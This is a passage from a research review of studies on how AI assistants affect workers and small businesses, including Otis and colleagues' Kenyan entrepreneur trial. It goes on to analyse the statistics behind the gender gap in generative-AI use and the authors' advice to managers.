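| 5,172 customer-support agents | Resolving customers' problems | 30–34% more resolved per hour | Small |
| 758 management consultants | Set consulting tasks | About 43% better | About 17% better |
| 1,174 Argentine adults | One written business problem | 1.24 s.d. better | 0.83 s.d. better |
| 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs | Running their own business | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better |

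In the Argentine experiment, people in the "weaker" group had completed less than half of a degree after secondary school or had never started one. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, studied several pieces of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the gap fell by about three quarters, to 0.14.

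That task differs from running a business in ways that could explain the opposite results. The researchers chose the problem and supplied all the information needed to solve it, and graders judged a piece of writing. An assistant could do most of the work, and Cruces and colleagues found that people who relied on it heavily scored well even when they put in little effort. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, judge which answers suited their customers, and spend their own time and money acting on them, so well-written advice did not help if the idea was wrong for the shop.

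Another difference is that Cruces and colleagues divided people by education, while the Kenyan trial divided them by business results. Many of the trial's low performers had probably been to college. Both studies could be right even if the tasks were identical, because AI might make up for a lack of schooling but not for poor commercial judgement.

A wider review, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to the task-based explanation. It classifies work as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: required knowledge, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and need for context. Novices tended to gain more from AI on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. More than 70% of the experiments reviewed used simple tasks, so the usual finding that AI narrows gaps may partly reflect researchers' choice of tasks.

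### New trials with small businesses

Other researchers are testing different kinds of AI help for small firms. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of a language model customised to help entrepreneurs understand their customers and increase demand. In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to evaluate voice-based training and a chatbot that people can talk to, with 1,200 business owners. The trial is due to end in December 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026). A spoken service could reach owners who would struggle with long written answers, a group largely missing from the Kenyan sample.

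Cirera (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plans to give businesses digital tools and show them how they compare with others in their industry. The comparison is meant to reduce overconfidence, which could matter if owners follow bad advice because they misjudge their position. The final survey will take place in 2027. A fourth trial, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), tests a short online course that introduces owners to generative AI and teaches basic business practices.

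These registrations do not yet report results. The trials also differ from the Kenyan one in several ways, including the country, the model and the kind of help, so a different result would not necessarily show what went wrong in Kenya. A more direct test would give every owner the same assistant and randomly offer some of them help choosing among its suggestions. Holtz told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help in this way. He also said the Kenyan assistant was "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the overwhelming majority of people, but the Kenyan trial tested only one version, so it cannot show which tweaks would work.

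Otis may already have evidence on this. Klinger (2024), who was developing AI tools for small businesses, mentioned in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* forthcoming work by Otis with a similar population and a differently designed AI mentor. Klinger described its results as "quite different" but gave no figures.

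## The gender gap in AI use and Otis's public statements on AI

AI could widen inequality if some groups use it less than others. In October 2024, Otis, Delecourt, Koning and Katelyn Cranney released a working paper, *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, which concluded that women use generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. They combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people with estimates of the share of women among users of popular AI platforms, and added new data from Kenya.

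### The pooled gap

The researchers searched Google Scholar for studies that recorded both gender and AI use. Alice Evans's essay about an early draft, *Are Women Missing Out on AI*, mentions samples of Danish workers, science postdocs and Kenyan entrepreneurs. That draft covered 16 studies, and women used AI less in 15 of them, according to the workplace publication Charter. The exception was a survey of technology workers by the consultancy BCG. Women in that survey were 3% more likely than men to use AI, mainly because of senior women in technical roles.

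In the early draft, women were 24.6% less likely than men to use AI. In the 18-study version, their odds of using it were 22% lower. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, attributes the 22% figure to 12 of the studies, while Stanford Social Innovation Review attributes it to all 18. Twelve seems more likely, since some studies probably did not publish the numbers needed to calculate odds.

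"Lower odds" and "less likely" mean different things. The odds are the number of people who use AI divided by the number who do not. If 50 out of 100 men use it, their odds are 1. Women's odds would then be 0.78, or about 44 women in 100, so their rate of use would be only 12% lower than the men's. The two measures are close when few people use AI. If 10% of men did, about 8% of women would, a rate 20% lower. Jackson's headline therefore fits the result only where AI use is rare, and it was already common in some surveys from this period. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) cites a household survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women had used AI.

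Researchers usually pool such results by calculating an odds ratio within each study and then averaging the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This compares women only with men from the same study, so including a survey of programmers, who are mostly men and use AI a lot, cannot by itself create a gap.

The platform data cover November 2022 to May 2024 and come from Similarweb, a company that estimates who visits websites. Women made up 42% of visitors to ChatGPT's website, 42.4% for the search tool Perplexity, 39.6% for the image generator Midjourney and 31.2% for Anthropic's Claude, but only 27.2% of ChatGPT app downloads. These figures support the surveys because they do not rely on people reporting their own AI use. But Similarweb estimates visitors' gender, and women's share of visitors does not measure the proportion of women who use a tool. If more men than women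 are online in a country, men will be over-represented on most websites there. The large difference between ChatGPT's website and its app suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count.

### What happened when women and men got the same offer

Women might use AI less because they have not heard of it or do not know how to get it. Otis and colleagues examined this with two samples in Kenya. In the larger sample, they asked 17,541 Facebook users whether they wanted guidance on downloading or accessing ChatGPT. Jackson reports that women were 13.1% less likely than men to take it up. The early draft gave this gap as 12%.

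The other sample was the group that received the WhatsApp assistant in the business trial. Women in that group were 14% less likely than men to seek its advice. If seeking advice means sending at least one message, the trial's totals imply that about 92% of men and 79% of women did so. Only about 107 women received the assistant, so the 13-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, which makes it much less precise than the Facebook result.

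In the Harvard version of the abstract, access in these studies "is equalized", while in Otis and colleagues' preprint it "is improved". "Improved" suits the Facebook sample better, because an offer of guidance does not give anyone a better phone, cheaper mobile data or more free time. The business trial came closer to equal access, since everyone in the group could already use WhatsApp and received the same free assistant.

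Neither sample shows how much of the gap comes from unequal access. The Kenyan gaps of 12% to 14% are smaller than the 24.6% in the early draft's surveys, but those surveys covered other countries and measured ordinary use rather than the response to an offer. Charter quotes the authors as saying that equal access might shrink the gap but probably would not close it. The Kenyan data support the second claim, but testing the first would require a comparison with similar Kenyans who received no offer.

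### Possible causes

Delecourt suggested three causes to Charter: people associate AI with men, women have less free time to experiment, and women may feel more strongly that using AI is cheating. Delecourt called this speculation, "not something we have shown in the paper". It would take an experiment to separate the explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

Some experimental evidence supports the third. Evans describes a study by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson at a Norwegian business school, where students reported whether they would use AI under different rules. With AI allowed, 87% of men and 83% of women intended to use it. Under a ban, the figures fell to 67% and 46%, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 21. These are students' intentions at one school, but they suggest that some women avoid AI because of the rules around it rather than because they dislike it.

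Differences in men's and women's jobs do not fully explain the gap. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that men in the occupations most exposed to AI were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupations, but that men and women differed little in less exposed occupations. Employers may contribute to the gap. In a US survey for the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), employed women were less likely than men to report training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI. Both men and women who had this support used AI more, although keen users may also seek out training.

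### The 2026 update

Cranney, Delecourt and Koning have since extended the analysis to 76 sources from more than 100 countries in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time*, which Otis did not co-author. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, reports that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI among roughly 319,000 respondents. Ethier gives the relative gap as 22%, which is correct only as a percentage of the women's rate. The table shows other ways to compare the two rates.

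| Measure | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 47.8 − 39.3 | 8.5 points |
| Relative to the women's rate | 8.5 ÷ 39.3 | 22% |
| Relative to the men's rate | 8.5 ÷ 47.8 | 18% |
| Women's odds relative to men's | (39.3 ÷ 60.7) ÷ (47.8 ÷ 52.2) = 0.71 | 29% lower |

So the 22% figure in both papers is a coincidence, not evidence that the gap stayed the same. Measured in odds, the newer gap is larger, at 29%. That isn't good evidence of growth either, because the percentages may come from combining respondents from all the surveys. Suppose one survey covers 800 male and 200 female programmers, and 80% of both the men and the women use AI. Another covers 400 male and 600 female office workers, and 30% of both use it. Combining the surveys would give 63% for men and 43% for women, even though neither survey has a gender gap.

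Cranney and colleagues' more useful finding is that the gap narrowed at first but has stayed at about 16% since early 2025. If this is again a percentage of the women's rate, women's use is about 14% below men's. The gap in percentage points can still grow while the relative gap stays constant. For example, if women's use rose from 40% to 60%, a 16% gap would grow from about 6 percentage points to 10.

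Recent American data suggest that women have caught up in trying AI but still use it less. In *The Gender Gap in AI*, Monica Anderson and Eugenie Park (2026) report on a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, which found that men and women were equally likely to use chatbots but men used them more often. The Shorenstein Center's survey found that women were more likely never to have used AI, but its desktop browsing data, which exclude phone use, showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%.

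These results cover only the US, so the gap could still have stalled worldwide. *From Exposure to Adoption* also cites international evidence from Bick and colleagues (2026) of much smaller gender differences by late 2025, which is harder to reconcile with a stall. One possible explanation is that the mix of countries and questions in the 76 sources changed over time. Still, Cranney and colleagues' web-traffic data are consistent with the American findings on time spent. They show that women spend less time on the ten most-visited AI tools and that the difference is growing for the most advanced products.

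### Could the gap reinforce itself?

Otis and colleagues also argue that a gap in use could make AI worse for women. AI companies can improve their models with data from users, such as requests and corrections. If most users are men, the companies will learn more about what men want, and the models may become less useful for tasks women do more often. Women would then have less reason to use them, and an even larger share of the data would come from men.

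The team measured only the first part of this loop, the difference in use. They present the rest as conjecture, writing that the gap "may result in early biases" in user data (quoted in Roberto 2025, *Gender Divide on AI Adoption*). They mention racial disparities in AI performance as a precedent, which makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it operates for gender. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* repeats the argument as a possibility but cites Otis and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

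The loop is more likely to work mainly through averages than through a shortage of data about women. In the Similarweb data, ChatGPT had about 173 million monthly visitors, of whom 42%, or more than 70 million, were women. Suppose a company tests a change that makes men rate answers one point higher and women one point lower. If 58 of every hundred users are men and 42 are women, the average rating rises by 0.16 points, and a company that looks only at the average will adopt the change. It could avoid this mistake by also checking each group's ratings.

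The loop could continue even if as many women as men used AI, because heavy users produce more data. If the Shorenstein Center's percentages applied to equal numbers of men and women with the same total browsing time, women would account for 39% of the time spent on AI. But the gap narrowed until early 2025, so any such loop was weaker than the forces drawing women to AI. Cranney and colleagues think growing familiarity is one of those forces, but they expect social and institutional obstacles to keep the gap from closing on its own.

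Otis and colleagues also warn that a lasting 25% gap in use could cost the US hundreds of billions of dollars in lost productivity, according to Jackson. Their estimate assumes that women who do not use AI would benefit from using it. Otis's own trial gives a reason to doubt this, since free access to an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on business performance. The case for removing obstacles such as unclear rules does not depend on the estimate, because women who would benefit from AI could then use it and others could still decline.

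### What Otis has said publicly about AI

Otis has said little about AI outside his research. According to his Innovation Growth Lab profile, he is interested in how generative AI can support "underserved people, places, and firms", which fits his research on small Kenyan businesses and the gender gap. His co-authors seem to do most of the press interviews. Delecourt and Koning gave interviews about the gender gap, and Holtz discussed the Kenya trial with Columbia Business School. Otis has no known public statements on catastrophic risk from AI, alignment or regulation.

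The fullest practical advice under Otis's name is in the magazine article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. MIT Sloan Management Review published it in April 2026 with Otis, Clarke, Delecourt, Holtz and Koning as authors, so the advice belongs to all five. They address managers who are introducing AI tools and recommend that they:

- look for harm to particular groups as well as the average effect
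- give weaker or less experienced staff tighter guardrails
- supply the AI with context, such as a firm's finances and competitors
- send high-stakes decisions to a human adviser
- add checklists, or warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins

The authors expect most people to get more from AI on narrow tasks, such as summarising documents or checking code for efficiency, than on open-ended ones. They also attribute the Kenyan losses to poor judgement more confidently than they do in the research paper.

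The first recommendation has the best support, because the trial's average hid a loss among low performers. The trial did not test the other recommendations, and some of its details suggest they may be hard to carry out. The Kenyan assistant's introduction already included a warning and a request for context, yet low performers still did worse. A general warning against discounts could also backfire, since many successful owners also reported using discounts or advertising.

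The authors also suggest a three-part audit in which managers check whether some groups avoid the tool, whether different users ask different questions or get different answers, and whether the resulting decisions help some users more than others. Usage records may be enough for the first check, which applies the gender-gap research within a single company. The last is much harder without a control group. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's version of the article calls for "rigorous measurement" but does not explain how a company could create a control group. A company could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff first, though most companies have so few employees that they could detect only large differences between groups.
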